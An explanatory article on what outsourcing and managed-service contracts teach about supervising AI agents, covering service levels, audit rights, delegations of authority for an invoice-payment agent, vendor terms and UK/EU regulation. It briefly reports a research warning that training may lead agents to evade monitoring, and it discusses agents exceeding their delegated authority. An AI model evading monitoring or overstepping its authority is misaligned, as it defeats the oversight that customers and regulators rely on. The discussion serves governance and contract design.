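# What managed-service and outsourcing contracts reveal about supervising AI agents

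## How an outsourcing contract supervises a supplier

In outsourcing, one organisation (the customer) pays another (the provider) to perform a continuing business function, such as running a payroll, staffing a help desk or paying bills. When the function involves computer systems, people in the industry often call it a managed service. Large companies have outsourced work for decades. According to Whale (2026), in *Agentic AI and the future of outsourcing*, they do so to move high-volume, rules-based work to specialists, which cuts costs and shifts some of the operational risk onto them.

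A customer rarely sees the provider's clerks and, unlike their employer, has no authority to change their instructions during the day or dismiss those who do poor work. The terms of the contract largely determine what the customer can find out about the work and what it can do when the work goes wrong.

### The supervision problem

The provider knows more about the work than the customer does, and because effort costs money, it can often earn more by doing less than the contract requires. Economists call this moral hazard. Ding and Yurcik, in *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market*, analyse it for companies that sell computer security as a service. The customer cannot see how hard the provider's staff are working, so it cannot tell whether a month without alarms means that there were no attacks or that the staff weren't looking for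 them. Ding and Yurcik look for the remedy in the design of the contract.

Moral hazard is one of several principal-agent problems, in which the "agent" is anyone who works on another's behalf, not only software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists discretion and loyalty alongside unequal information. The provider needs discretion because no set of instructions covers every case, and loyalty matters because the provider may use that discretion in its own favour.

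A customer in a regulated industry remains responsible for the work it outsources. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* states that using a provider does not diminish a bank's responsibility to operate safely and within the law. Examiners from the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, assess outsourced activities as though the bank had performed them itself. A bank may obtain an indemnity, a provider's promise to cover certain losses, but it keeps its duties. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms manage technology risk, including the risk from their providers. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, has confirmed that these firms remain fully responsible for their obligations under the Act and cannot delegate them. Most companies face lighter rules than banks do, but their clients usually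 have a contract with the company and none with its provider, so they still bring their complaints to the company.

A customer may see little of what its supplier does, as the British government found when it outsourced the electronic tagging of offenders. From 2005, G4S and Serco fitted tags to people under curfew in England and Wales and monitored whether they stayed at home. By 2013 the government had spent £722 million on the contracts, according to the National Audit Office's *The Ministry of Justice's electronic monitoring contracts* (2013). The ministry had a team to manage the contracts, monthly service levels, and the power to impose financial penalties or terminate, but it did not have its own count of the people on tags. Officials had planned to check the providers' databases remotely, but technical difficulties ended that project in 2006, and the government relied on the providers'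 figures afterwards.

Both companies charged for monitoring that had stopped. They considered an order open until a court or prison formally closed it, and the paperwork often never came. Their computer systems needed an end date for every order. Bail orders typically had none, so G4S entered the year 2020 and Serco the year 3000. In one case, Serco could not install its equipment in July 2008 because the property owner refused to have the person in the house. Serco still billed for almost five years, at a cost of about £15,500.

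The practice came to light as the contracts were ending. The ministry asked bidders for the next round to supply supporting data, and officials thought the average length of G4S's orders looked odd. G4S's explanation did not reassure them, so the ministry commissioned a forensic audit, which cost more than £2 million. Civil Service World's *HMPPS says ‘lessons have been learned’* records that G4S eventually repaid more than £100 million and Serco £70.5 million. Investigations by the Serious Fraud Office led to fines of £38.5 million for G4S and £19.2 million for Serco.

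Serco told the National Audit Office that it had been open about its charging throughout, and G4S said that it had explained its reading of the contract in writing in 2009. The size of the fines suggests that more than a difference of interpretation was at stake. But if the companies' account is even partly right, the ministry had some of the information it needed and did not act on it for years. In that case, concealment was only part of the problem, because the ministry also failed to use the means of supervision it had.

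Careless work can cost a client more than false billing. Clorox, a US maker of household products, is suing Cognizant, which ran its help desk, over a cyberattack in 2023. According to Carrier Management (2025), the complaint includes partial transcripts in which support staff allegedly reset passwords for an intruder without asking even for an employee number. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the $380 million suit go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). Whoever wins, the attack hit Clorox first, and the two companies are now arguing over what Cognizant had agreed to do.

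### Four mechanisms and what they assume

Customers supervise outsourcing suppliers mainly through contract terms on service levels, audit, incident reporting and exit. All four developed between organisations staffed by people, and each rests on an assumption about the supplier.

A service level agreement (SLA) sets measurable performance targets and the consequences of missing them, usually a service credit, which is a reduction in fees agreed in advance. US bank regulators warn against targets that reward volume or speed without regard for accuracy. A help desk could meet such a target by quickly resetting passwords for anyone who calls. Serco's current tagging contract measures whether it makes two timely attempts to fit a tag in 95% of cases. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) shows that Serco met this target in February 2026 but tagged only 62% of the people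 it visited. Some of those people were out or refused, which Serco could not control. Adding more measures may not help. In *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement*, an empirical study, satisfactory outcomes became less common as the number of metrics rose, though part of that may reflect the work itself, since contracts with hard-to-measure goals also tend to use more metrics. Service credits work only if the provider has money to lose and will change its behaviour to avoid losing it.

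The right to audit allows the customer, or someone it sends, to inspect the provider's records, systems or premises. In practice many customers accept a standard report from an independent auditor, which the provider shows to all its clients. The forensic audit of the tagging contracts went much further. The auditors visited call centres, accompanied field staff fitting tags, tested the billing process, reviewed individual cases and interviewed a former employee. Such an audit relies on the provider having accurate records and on somebody being able to explain them.

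The provider must also tell the customer promptly about a security breach or a serious lapse in compliance, because the customer often has no other way of hearing about it. Under terms that US bank regulators describe as typical, the notice also includes an estimate of the effects and the steps the provider will take to correct them. A company can't report what nobody in it has noticed, so this duty depends on people who recognise that something is wrong and speak up, sometimes against their employer's wishes. In the tagging affair, a former G4S call-centre worker took a series of allegations about the company's operations to both the ministry and the National Audit Office at around the time officials were querying the data.

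Exit terms set notice periods, require the return or destruction of the customer's data and allocate the costs of moving. A fuller exit plan lists the steps for transferring the service to another provider or back in-house. Leaving is often harder than the contract makes it look. The European Central Bank reviewed outsourcing by the large banks it supervises and found that about 82% of the critical or important arrangements were difficult or impossible to replace (summarised in Arthur Cox, 2025). The departing provider has to help a successor take over business it is losing, so it needs a reason to cooperate, such as final payments or the hope of future work. G4S and Serco withdrew from the tagging tender in 2013, and Civil Service World later reported that both had won new tagging contracts.

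### Outsourcing and software subscriptions

Companies get much of their software under a different kind of contract, a software subscription, also called software as a service (SaaS). The customer pays for access to a program that the vendor hosts, and is responsible for what its own staff do with it. If a company's clerk uses rented accounting software to pay the wrong bill, the company bears the loss. If the company has outsourced bill-paying and the provider's clerk makes the same mistake, the provider has performed its service badly, and the contract specifies the consequences.

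Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) gives 99.99% uptime (the share of time the system is available) as a common standard in software subscriptions. Many subscriptions for AI products also disclaim nearly all warranties and supply the software "as is". An outsourcing contract instead defines the service as a set of tasks, and its service levels measure how well the provider completes them. It can also include a delegation of authority, which states in writing what the provider may do, may not do and must refer to a human. For instance, a help desk might have authority to book a repair visit but not to offer a refund.

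This division worked well enough when people did the work and software ran only when instructed. It is harder to apply to a program that a vendor licenses like software but that does the work itself.

### AI agents, and three ways of using them

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal and acts on other systems without needing approval for each step. Kolt contrasts the "copilot", a language model that produces text when asked, with the "autopilot", which takes actions on a user's behalf. The model developer is the company that trains the underlying model. It may sell agents itself, but it often supplies the model to another company that builds and sells them.

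Suppose a company receives 20,000 invoices a month from firms that sell it goods. An AI agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and releases the payment if they match. It refers doubtful cases to a person. Nobody approves the ordinary payments individually, because that would defeat the purpose of having the agent. A mistake can mean paying for goods the company never ordered or leaving an honest seller unpaid. As an example of an accuracy target for this kind of work, Mayer Brown suggests that the agent should process 99% of invoices correctly against the purchase order.

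How much of the older machinery applies to this agent depends on who runs it, and there are three possibilities to keep apart.

The company may hire a provider that uses agents to perform the service. It buys a result, correctly paid invoices, much as it would have when the provider employed clerks, and its counterparty has a bank balance, an office and other clients. Whale expects some providers to resist liability for errors once AI does the work, but thinks customers can insist on it if they buy a managed service that includes oversight, not just technology. The provider may rely on a longer chain of companies, including the model developer, and the customer will often have no contract with any of them. Subcontracting chains are not new. The European Central Bank's review identified an average of four subcontractors for each main contract.

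Alternatively, the company runs its own agent on a licensed model. Its staff connect the agent to the payment system, write its instructions and decide which invoices it must refer to a person. Whale points out that the risk of errors then shifts back to the company, whereas an outsourcing provider would be liable for them under its contract. In the United States, few laws or court decisions mention AI agents explicitly, but Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) concludes from existing law that companies will have to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do. The company's contract for the model is likely to resemble a software subscription, and the licensor does not promise that the invoices will be right.

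The remaining case is an agent whose operator, the person or company that set it to work, cannot be found or cannot pay. The company in the example might receive a stream of convincing false invoices from such an agent, or discover after a loss that the cheap provider it hired was a shell with no assets. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that if AI systems could be legal persons, their owners could create them at almost no cost and split their business among many, each with very little capital to meet a claim (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). This is hypothetical for now, because the law does not treat an agent as a legal person, and Gervais and Nay (2026) also deny that status to AI systems generally in *The Phantom Agent*. However, an ordinary company with no money leaves an injured customer in much the same position.

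## The case for treating AI agents as an outsourced service

Customers who subscribe to software are responsible for the results because their own staff decide how to use it. An AI agent makes many of those decisions itself, in ways that depend on how the seller designed it. Several law firms that negotiate outsourcing contracts conclude that the seller is providing a service, whatever the contract calls the product, and should accept a service provider's obligations.

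The case for a service contract depends on who controls the agent. The law firm Mayer Brown places agent products along a range, from general-purpose tools that customers use to build and direct their own agents, to finished products that customers can barely change, such as an agent that answers suppliers' questions about payments. The case is strongest for the finished products. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) finds a contradiction in the usual terms: the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves, but the customer bears the consequences if that behaviour breaks the law.

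It is reasonable to expect customers to check a chatbot's draft before using it, but checking everything an agent does would cancel the savings from using one. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) questions how customers can rely on agents when developers refuse to take responsibility for how those agents perform.

These firms have an interest in the comparison, since they know and sell outsourcing contracts. However, most of the terms they propose are already in contracts that providers of human labour sign.

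### Six clauses

In February 2026, Mayer Brown proposed replacing six clauses of a typical subscription agreement with clauses adapted from contracts for outsourced business processes.

| Clause | Typical subscription | Outsourcing-style replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access to a hosted platform; the customer answers for all use of it | A list of tasks the provider will complete with agents, a delegation of authority, and rules on when an agent must ask a human |
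| Warranties | None, or only that the software matches its documentation | Competent work by staff and agents alike; compliance with the law and the delegation |
| Service levels | Uptime | Accuracy, timeliness, complaints |
| Indemnities | Claims that the software infringes someone's intellectual property | Wider cover for outsiders' claims over actions that exceed the agent's authority |
| Audit | A standard auditor's report, shared among many customers | Access to the agents' decision logs and a right to assess their performance |
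| Data and training | A broad licence for the vendor to use customer data | Customer ownership of inputs and outputs; no training without consent |

The other clauses depend on the scope. A contract that promises only access to a platform gives no way to tell whether an agent did something it shouldn't have. If the contract lists the agent's tasks and limits, a payment the agent makes outside them is a breach. The provider can also defend itself by showing that the agent kept to the limits.

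Outsourcing providers have always employed workers whose results vary, and they still promise competent work and leave the acceptable rate of error to the service levels. AI vendors cite similar variability when they say they cannot warrant even that a product will match its documentation. They say AI models are probabilistic and may respond differently to the same input.

Those service levels have to change because an agent can be available all month and still make expensive mistakes. Besides measuring invoice accuracy, Mayer Brown suggests that the agent should act on 99% of support tickets within the agreed time, and that fewer than 1% of its autonomous actions should lead to consumer complaints. It advises customers to ask the people who run the process how they recognize good work, then base measures on their answers. Customers would then receive service credits for poor work as well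 as downtime.

The usual indemnity covers a risk largely unrelated to the work agents do. Clifford Chance's examples of harm to outsiders include incorrect orders sent to suppliers, biased rejections of job applicants and illegal use of personal data. Under a typical subscription, a customer facing a claim over such harm has no clear way to recover the cost from the vendor. Mayer Brown proposes that the provider cover claims that arise when an agent exceeds its delegated authority or breaks the rules set for it.

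Some subscriptions give the vendor more audit rights than they give the customer. The vendor may inspect the customer to check that it isn't using more licences than it paid for, while the customer receives a general report. Yet the customer has to explain the agent's actions to regulators and courts. Mayer Brown therefore wants the provider to log every decision an agent makes, in a form people can read, and to let the customer inspect the logs.

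Subscription vendors often reserve the right to use customer data to "improve the service", which can include training their models on confidential information. For the invoice agent, that information includes the price the company pays each supplier. An outsourcing provider handles data on its client's behalf, so the division of rights is clearer. Mayer Brown would still let customers agree to training when it benefits them. A company might let the provider learn from the false invoices the company receives if other customers agree to the same.

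### Judging an agent's work as if people had done it

Outsourcing providers generally promise to work in a "good, professional, diligent, and workmanlike manner" and to meet their industry's standards. Mayer Brown would apply that warranty both to the people who build and monitor the agents and to the agents' own work, "as if performed by people". Vorys' *Agentic AI* also recommends extending the warranty this way.

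The extra words let the customer compare what the agent did with what a competent person would have done. Without them, a provider could argue that its engineers were diligent and that the concept of diligence doesn't apply to software. Suppose the agent pays an invoice twice because the second copy arrived under a different file name. A competent clerk would have noticed the identical invoice number, so the provider has broken the warranty, however careful its engineers were. If the agent pays a forged invoice good enough to fool an experienced clerk, the provider probably hasn't broken it.

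The standard expected of a human clerk is sometimes a poor fit for an agent. An agent can compare each new invoice with every earlier one in seconds, so a clerk's standard may be too low. An agent may also make fewer mistakes than clerks overall but make some that no clerk would, and each of those could be a breach. These are good reasons to include measured service levels as well as the warranty.

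Vorys also suggests that the provider promise to configure the service so that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its authorisation, spending limit or approval requirements. A customer should ask for the same promise without the word "knowingly", which invites a dispute about what a piece of software knew, something the customer would struggle to prove.

Mayer Brown balances its wider indemnity with exceptions for the customer's own failures. The provider would not cover harm caused by the customer's misconfiguration, by faulty customer data, or by an action that someone at the customer explicitly approved after the agent referred it to them. The first two exceptions are easy to justify. If the customer's staff set a payment limit of $50,000 when they meant $5,000, or if the customer's purchase orders are wrong, the provider may have had no way to prevent the loss.

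The exception for approved actions needs more care, because every referral that ends in approval moves risk from the provider to the customer. If an agent refers too many invoices, staff will approve hundreds a day while paying little attention to any of them. A service level for the referral rate can discourage this. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), which covers contracts with firms that build agents into a customer's own systems, includes the rate of handoffs to humans among its suggested measures. It also recommends that a firm blaming the customer for a missed target should give prompt notice, continue unaffected work and show through a root-cause analysis that the customer's failure was responsible. The same conditions would stop a provider from blaming every error on bad data.

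### A delegation of authority for the invoice agent

Vorys sorts an agent's possible actions into those it may carry out alone, those it may only recommend, those that need human approval and those it may never take. For the invoice agent, with illustrative amounts, the delegation might read:

- The agent may pay an invoice of up to $5,000 without asking if the supplier is on the approved list, the invoice matches the purchase order and delivery record, and the supplier's bank details have not changed since the last payment. It may pay at most $20,000 a day to any one supplier and $500,000 a day in total.
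- The agent may recommend paying early in return for a discount, or correcting a purchase order, but may do neither itself.
- A named member of the accounts team must approve any larger invoice, a supplier's first invoice, any payment to new bank details, and anything that looks like a duplicate or has no purchase order.
- The agent may never add a supplier, change bank details, split a payment to stay under a limit, alter its own permissions or accept legal terms on the company's behalf.
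- If records are missing or contradict each other, the agent must hold the payment and refer it.

The ban on accepting legal terms follows one of Vorys's examples of forbidden actions. The others are contacting a regulator and changing security controls.

An agent's performance can deteriorate even if the delegated task stays the same. After a model update, for instance, the agent might start to misread part-deliveries as complete ones. The vendor would still meet an uptime target, because the system is available. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes clauses that address this drift by requiring the vendor to detect unexpected results and to pause or retrain the model even when the system counts as available. Some also require a period in "shadow mode", in which the agent works alongside the live process without affecting it until someone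 has validated its performance. Other clauses set a deadline for retraining or let the customer suspend the agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees. Human providers retrain staff too, but a model update can affect every invoice overnight, whereas a change in one clerk's habits affects only the invoices that clerk handles.

### Service provider or amended subscription

Faegre Drinker describes two routes to a better contract, one of which makes the vendor a service provider. The vendor runs the agent itself and remains responsible for the quality of the result. It must disclose where it uses agents and get approval for those functions. Separate promises about availability matter much less, because an outage doesn't excuse late work. The parties may still agree to lower targets when the cause is outside their control.

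If the vendor refuses that role, the customer can keep the subscription but add targets for error rates, accuracy and turnaround time, along with tools to audit the agent and monitor it in real time. Where accuracy is hard to measure, the parties might instead compare the customer's costs with past spending to see whether the agent delivers the promised savings, though Faegre Drinker acknowledges that this does not solve the accuracy problem. The firm also advises customers to count the hours their staff spend reviewing the agent's work, which vendors' savings estimates could otherwise leave out.

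A company with few technical staff is better off with the service contract, because it makes one provider responsible for the result. An amended subscription suits a company that wants to run the agent itself and has staff who can. Vorys treats the choice as a matter of degree. Lawyers adapted licences for installed software to online subscriptions more than two decades ago, then stretched those subscriptions to cover generative AI, and Vorys thinks contracts for agents need to move further towards services.

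### What agent vendors' contracts offer

In March 2026 the law firm Faegre Drinker reported that most agent products were still sold on standard subscription terms with little or no change, and that vendors typically committed only to availability. This was the firm's impression rather than a count, but several vendors' published contracts are consistent with it.

Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, grants customers a right to use its platform under its *Platform Services Agreement* (2026), last updated in August. Its performance warranty is that the platform will operate substantially as the documentation describes. Customers must evaluate an agent's output before relying or acting on it, and output is defined to include the agent's actions. This requirement makes sense for a draft reply, but once an agent has issued a refund, the customer can only evaluate it afterward.

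Sierra also sells Horizon, whose agents contact people on a customer's behalf, for example to make a sale. Sierra's *Horizon Service-Specific Terms* (2026) state that these agents act "without human review of each individual action". Any action that follows the customer's configuration counts as authorised by the customer. The customer must also defend Sierra against outsiders' claims arising from the contacts, unless Sierra broke the agreement or ignored a properly recorded opt-out. Under Mayer Brown's indemnity, the provider would instead indemnify the customer when an agent exceeded its authority.

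Sierra's pricing looks more like outsourcing than its liability terms do. According to Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, the company "gets paid only when we complete a task for you". PYMNTS's *Contracting for Agentic AI Is Starting to Look Like Outsourcing* describes a wider move towards charging for each refund resolved or invoice reconciled. Under such pricing, a vendor isn't paid when the agent fails to finish a task. But if the agent finishes the task wrongly, Sierra's standard terms leave most of the resulting loss with the customer. Order forms can override those terms, so large customers may have negotiated better ones.

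Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), for AI coding agents, supplies the service "as is" and disclaims liability for the consequences of a customer's failure to review output, a term that again includes actions. It also forbids customers to publish benchmarks or performance information, which makes it harder for buyers to learn from each other what accuracy to demand. However, Cognition already agrees not to train models on customer data without written consent, as Mayer Brown recommends. Sierra reserves the right to use customer material to improve its products once it has removed personal identifiers.

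The nearest commercial equivalent of the invoice agent comes from Ramp, a payments company. PYMNTS's *Ramp Adds AI Agents for Invoice Processing* reported in October 2025 that Ramp's new agents automate the coding, approval and payment of invoices. A year later, Ramp's agreement made customers responsible for reviewing the accuracy of content its software generates for them, according to an automated summary in *Ramp Terms of Service* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The summary doesn't make clear whether a payment decision counts as content. ConductAtlas also quotes a May 2026 version of the terms, under which Ramp supplied all its services "as is and as available".

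Some vendors offer financial guarantees for their agents. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) lets new customers of its customer-service agent, Fin, reclaim up to $1 million in fees within 90 days if they have used it in at least 250 paid conversations. According to Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, a separate programme pays customers $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65% of conversations, which Intercom gives as the human rate. Only customers in North America or Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month qualify. This programme holds Fin to a human benchmark, but it measures how many conversations the agent resolves, not the harm done by wrong answers.

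Negotiated deals appear to be ahead of the standard forms. In *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, Shelkey (2026) reports that more deals include accuracy thresholds and obligations to fix poor results. Shelkey heads the technology contracts practice at Morgan Lewis, so he mainly sees buyers who can afford to negotiate. Even with these buyers, he says, vendors resist and the balance is shifting slowly, at least where AI performs critical tasks.

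### Why providers resist, and what a narrow delegation changes

Providers have reasons beyond wanting easy terms to resist guaranteeing an agent's results. Mayer Brown's June guidance points out that an agent may fail because of poor customer data, unwritten rules in the customer's business, an outage elsewhere or a change to another company's model. Model suppliers accept little of the risk. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes the business customer solely responsible for its use of outputs and for evaluating their accuracy, and Reworked, a trade publication, finds similar terms at Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. A provider that builds on one of these models and guarantees the result to its customer will probably have to bear the loss if the agent fails.

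The fees may also be small compared with the possible harm. Suppose the provider charges $1 an invoice, or $20,000 a month. Covering one misdirected payment of $200,000 would take ten months of fees. Providers can charge more for taking on such risks, as human outsourcing firms do. BILL runs an invoice-payment platform, and its *General Terms of Service* (2023), written before it offered AI agents, state that prices would be "substantially different" without the limits on its liability. The terms promise "workmanlike" conduct only in how BILL provisions the service, and business customers generally remain liable for erroneous payments.

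Mayer Brown replies that a provider may be more willing to warrant that its agents will stay within their delegated authority the more precisely the contract defines that authority. The payment system can enforce the limits in the draft above by rejecting any unapproved payment over $5,000, whatever the agent attempts, and by stopping payments to a supplier once the day's total reaches $20,000. A provider that controls those settings takes little risk in promising that the agent will stay within the limits.

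Accuracy is more expensive to guarantee. An agent can stay within every limit and still pay $4,000 for goods that never arrived. A narrow delegation reduces the size of such mistakes but doesn't prevent them, so the provider also needs to know how often they happen. Because one successful trial proves little about a system whose results vary, Mayer Brown suggests acceptance tests on an agreed set of cases, with minimum scores. If testing showed one wrong payment in every 1,000 invoices, at an average of $300, the provider could expect 20 errors a month costing $6,000, or 30 cents an invoice, which it could add to its price. That estimate would be too low if an update caused the same error in hundreds of invoices at once. The provider's liability might then approach the daily limit of $500,000, so it will still want a cap.

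Tighter limits also reduce the savings. If the agent refers a tenth of the invoices to staff who spend five minutes on each, the reviews take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. The parties can start with narrow limits and widen them as evidence of the agent's accuracy accumulates.

Clifford Chance warns that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to negotiate terms at all, and advises customers with weak contractual protection to restrict what their agents can do. These customers can still state in writing what an agent is authorized to do and enforce those limits through their own payment systems, but they will have to supervise the agent themselves and pay for any mistakes it makes within the limits.

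## The case that outsourcing oversight does not carry over

An outsourcing contract assumes that the provider understands its own work well enough to make promises about it. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) doubt that any single company understands an AI agent that well. Chris Reed is a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, and Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research. The paper is about regulation, but much of its argument also applies to contracts, because a regulator that holds a bank responsible for its agent expects the bank to foresee and prevent problems, and a customer expects the same of a provider it holds responsible.

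### Knowledge and control in different hands

It makes sense to hold people responsible for work when they know the risks and can do something about them. Reed's team adopts the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's point that the same party must have this knowledge and this ability at the same time. A manager can prevent a careless clerk's next mistake only if the manager knows the clerk is careless and is able to reassign him.

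The model developer, the provider and the customer each have only part of the knowledge about an AI agent and part of the control over it. The developer knows the weaknesses its own tests found, but not what customers will use the model for. The provider adapts the model to a particular kind of work, and is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The customer knows its business best, but may know nothing about what the developer and the provider discovered or assumed.

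Suppose the model behind the invoice agent sometimes misreads tables that continue onto a second page. The developer has noticed this but considers it minor. The provider hasn't heard about it and builds an agent that reads scanned invoices. The customer has one large supplier that sends six-page invoices. Each company has behaved reasonably, but the agent pays that supplier the wrong amount every month.

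Companies have always answered for their employees' mistakes, but Reed and colleagues object to regulators treating an AI agent as one more employee, because agents are harder to predict than people. An agent may mistake a correlation for a cause or accept risks that its user would have refused, and such differences are hard to spot in advance.

### What a contract cannot bring out

The customer could require the provider to disclose what it knows about the agent, and the provider could require the same of the developer. According to Reed and colleagues, this would help only in part, because companies will keep some information confidential for commercial reasons. The customer also has to know what to ask for. The company in the example would have to ask about tables that run over two pages, and it would probably think to do so only after the payments had gone wrong. If it asked for every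 known limitation instead, it might receive a long list in which the problem with tables looked irrelevant.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing and to give information about the models to companies that build on them. But this information is generic. A developer can list known biases in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

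Some risks arise only when the parts run together. A disclosure clause doesn't help with these, because nobody knows about them until the agent starts work.

### Review after the event

If companies cannot foresee the risks, they have to rely more on finding and correcting failures. Outsourcing customers do much of this after the work is done, through monthly reports and periodic audits. An agent carries out its own decisions, so a wrong payment has already gone out by the time anyone reviews it.

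Reed and colleagues also argue that a past failure may reveal little about the next one. An agent can respond differently to the same input, and its explanations of its behavior are unreliable. A regulator that finds a breach at one bank therefore cannot easily tell whether the agent will repeat it, or whether other banks should worry. Reviews may become a formality, especially because a company that monitors its agents closely creates evidence against itself.

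The paper concludes that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions is not enough, and that companies must use technical means to restrict what the agent can do. The invoice agent's payment limits are such a restriction if the payment system enforces them.

### Rules that reach the suppliers

Reed's team would keep the customer mainly responsible but extend regulation to its suppliers. One way is to make regulated customers obtain certain terms from their suppliers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already does this for outsourcing by financial firms in SYSC 8, a chapter of its rulebook. A firm must ensure that its provider discloses any development that could materially affect its ability to do the work effectively and lawfully. The provider must also cooperate with the regulator and give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises.

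These rules bind the financial firm, but they have led outsourcing providers to offer special terms for the sector. The disclosure duty also helps customers who don't know what to ask, because the provider has to judge what is relevant, though this still depends on the provider recognising the risk. A company outside finance, like the one with the invoice agent, may have no regulator to strengthen its position in negotiations. Reed and colleagues suggest that even official guidance on what customers should ask for would make it harder for suppliers to refuse.

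Regulators can also oversee important suppliers directly. Under the UK's critical third parties regime, which took effect in 2025, the Treasury can designate a supplier if failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then jointly oversee those services. A designated supplier must submit a self-assessment every year, test how it would cope with various scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents.

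Reed's team expected major AI providers to be on the Treasury's list of critical third parties by the end of 2026. By early December the Treasury had designated nine suppliers, none of them a specialist AI developer. In July it announced Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (*UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Large cloud companies also sell access to AI models, but the oversight covers only their systemic services to finance, and the July announcement did not list those services.

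According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. The committee welcomed the July designations but noted that specific AI firms might also need to be designated. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes a process in which the supplier has three months to make its case and a decision can take up to three more, so a process that began in December 2026 could last until June 2027.

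The EU has a similar power under DORA, its law on technology risk in finance. The 19 suppliers its authorities designated in November 2025 do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

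Designation would not be enough. Reed and colleagues warn that foreign governments may object to British rules for their companies, and that regulators may lack the expertise to combine what customers and suppliers tell them. They think this expertise may exist only inside the major AI companies, and suggest requiring those companies to do the analysis. Regulators would then depend on the companies they oversee, much as the Ministry of Justice depended on the tagging companies for its figures. The regime also mainly addresses disruption, and a developer could keep its model running without a break while agents built on it paid the wrong invoices.

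### As good as a human, and watched at work

Regulators also need a standard for judging an agent's decisions. For some work, such as reading medical scans, they can measure performance and set a minimum. Most work has no agreed measure, and people in the same profession judge each other. Reed and colleagues propose that an agent doing such work should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, so that experienced people can still assess it. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

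This resembles Mayer Brown's warranty that agents will work as competently as people, and it has some of the same weaknesses. Reed's team argues that companies already accept the risk of an employee going rogue and will have to accept it for agents. That fits poorly with the paper's earlier argument that agents are less predictable than employees.

The remaining proposal is to monitor agents while they act. Human reviewers would have immediate access to logs, test results and system documentation, clear ways to raise problems, and possibly the authority to suspend the agent. No team of people could keep up with a busy agent, so Reed and colleagues expect software to do most of the monitoring. They also warn that training may lead an agent to evade monitoring, and automation does not remove that risk.

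### What the Mills Review found

In *The Mills Review*, written for the FCA, Mills (2026) is more confident that the existing rules will last. The review describes five levels of AI use in retail finance, based on what the human does. People may use AI as a tool, work alongside it, decide on its recommendations, approve actions it has prepared, or observe while it acts within agreed limits. On this scale, staff observe the invoice agent's ordinary payments and approve the ones it refers to them.

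UK financial firms must name the senior managers responsible for each area of the business, and those managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. Mills finds that this works well as long as people make the decisions. When people only approve or observe them, the regulator may struggle to identify anyone who was really in control. Firms and their managers remain accountable even for the behaviour of a model they cannot change. None of the firms Mills consulted wanted to change that principle, but respondents asked for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

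Mills and Reed's team therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both would keep the customer responsible, and both think that responsibility will be harder to exercise. Mills would address this mainly through guidance and monitoring, whereas Reed and colleagues think regulation must also reach the suppliers who hold the knowledge the customer lacks. Mills partly agrees, recommending that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers under the critical third parties regime.

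On supervision, Mills is most concerned about harm that no single firm can see. An update to a widely used model might change decisions slightly at many firms. Each firm would notice a shift too small to act on, but the total harm across the market could be large. Mills recommends that the FCA build AI tools to compare results across firms in near real time, with human supervisors still deciding when to intervene. The FCA's board and executives will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

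### New in kind or only in degree

Outsourcing customers have never had full knowledge or control, as the tagging contracts showed, and their providers often used subcontractors long before AI agents existed. A longer supply chain makes this problem worse but doesn't make it a different kind of problem.

Late review is also a familiar problem in outsourcing, but an agent's speed makes it more expensive. At its limit of $500,000 a day, the invoice agent could pay out about $10 million in the 20 working days between monthly reviews. Most of those payments would be correct, but an error that began just after one review could affect a month's invoices before the next review.

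Outsourcing customers could assume that somebody at the provider knew what was going on. In the tagging affair, the forensic auditors could find people to ask about the billing. With an agent, there may be nobody in the chain who can explain a decision. This is a difference in kind, because a contract can make a company share what it knows and penalise it for hiding things, but cannot produce knowledge that nobody has.

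Customers and providers can work around some of this ignorance. A provider can base its price on how often an agent makes mistakes without knowing why it makes them. A customer can often stop a mistake from recurring without knowing its cause. If the agent pays an invoice twice, a check for repeated invoice numbers in the payment system will block that error in future. The argument that past failures teach little is therefore too strong for narrow tasks with results that are easy to check. It is more persuasive for open-ended work, such as negotiating with suppliers, where a simple rule would not catch a bad decision.

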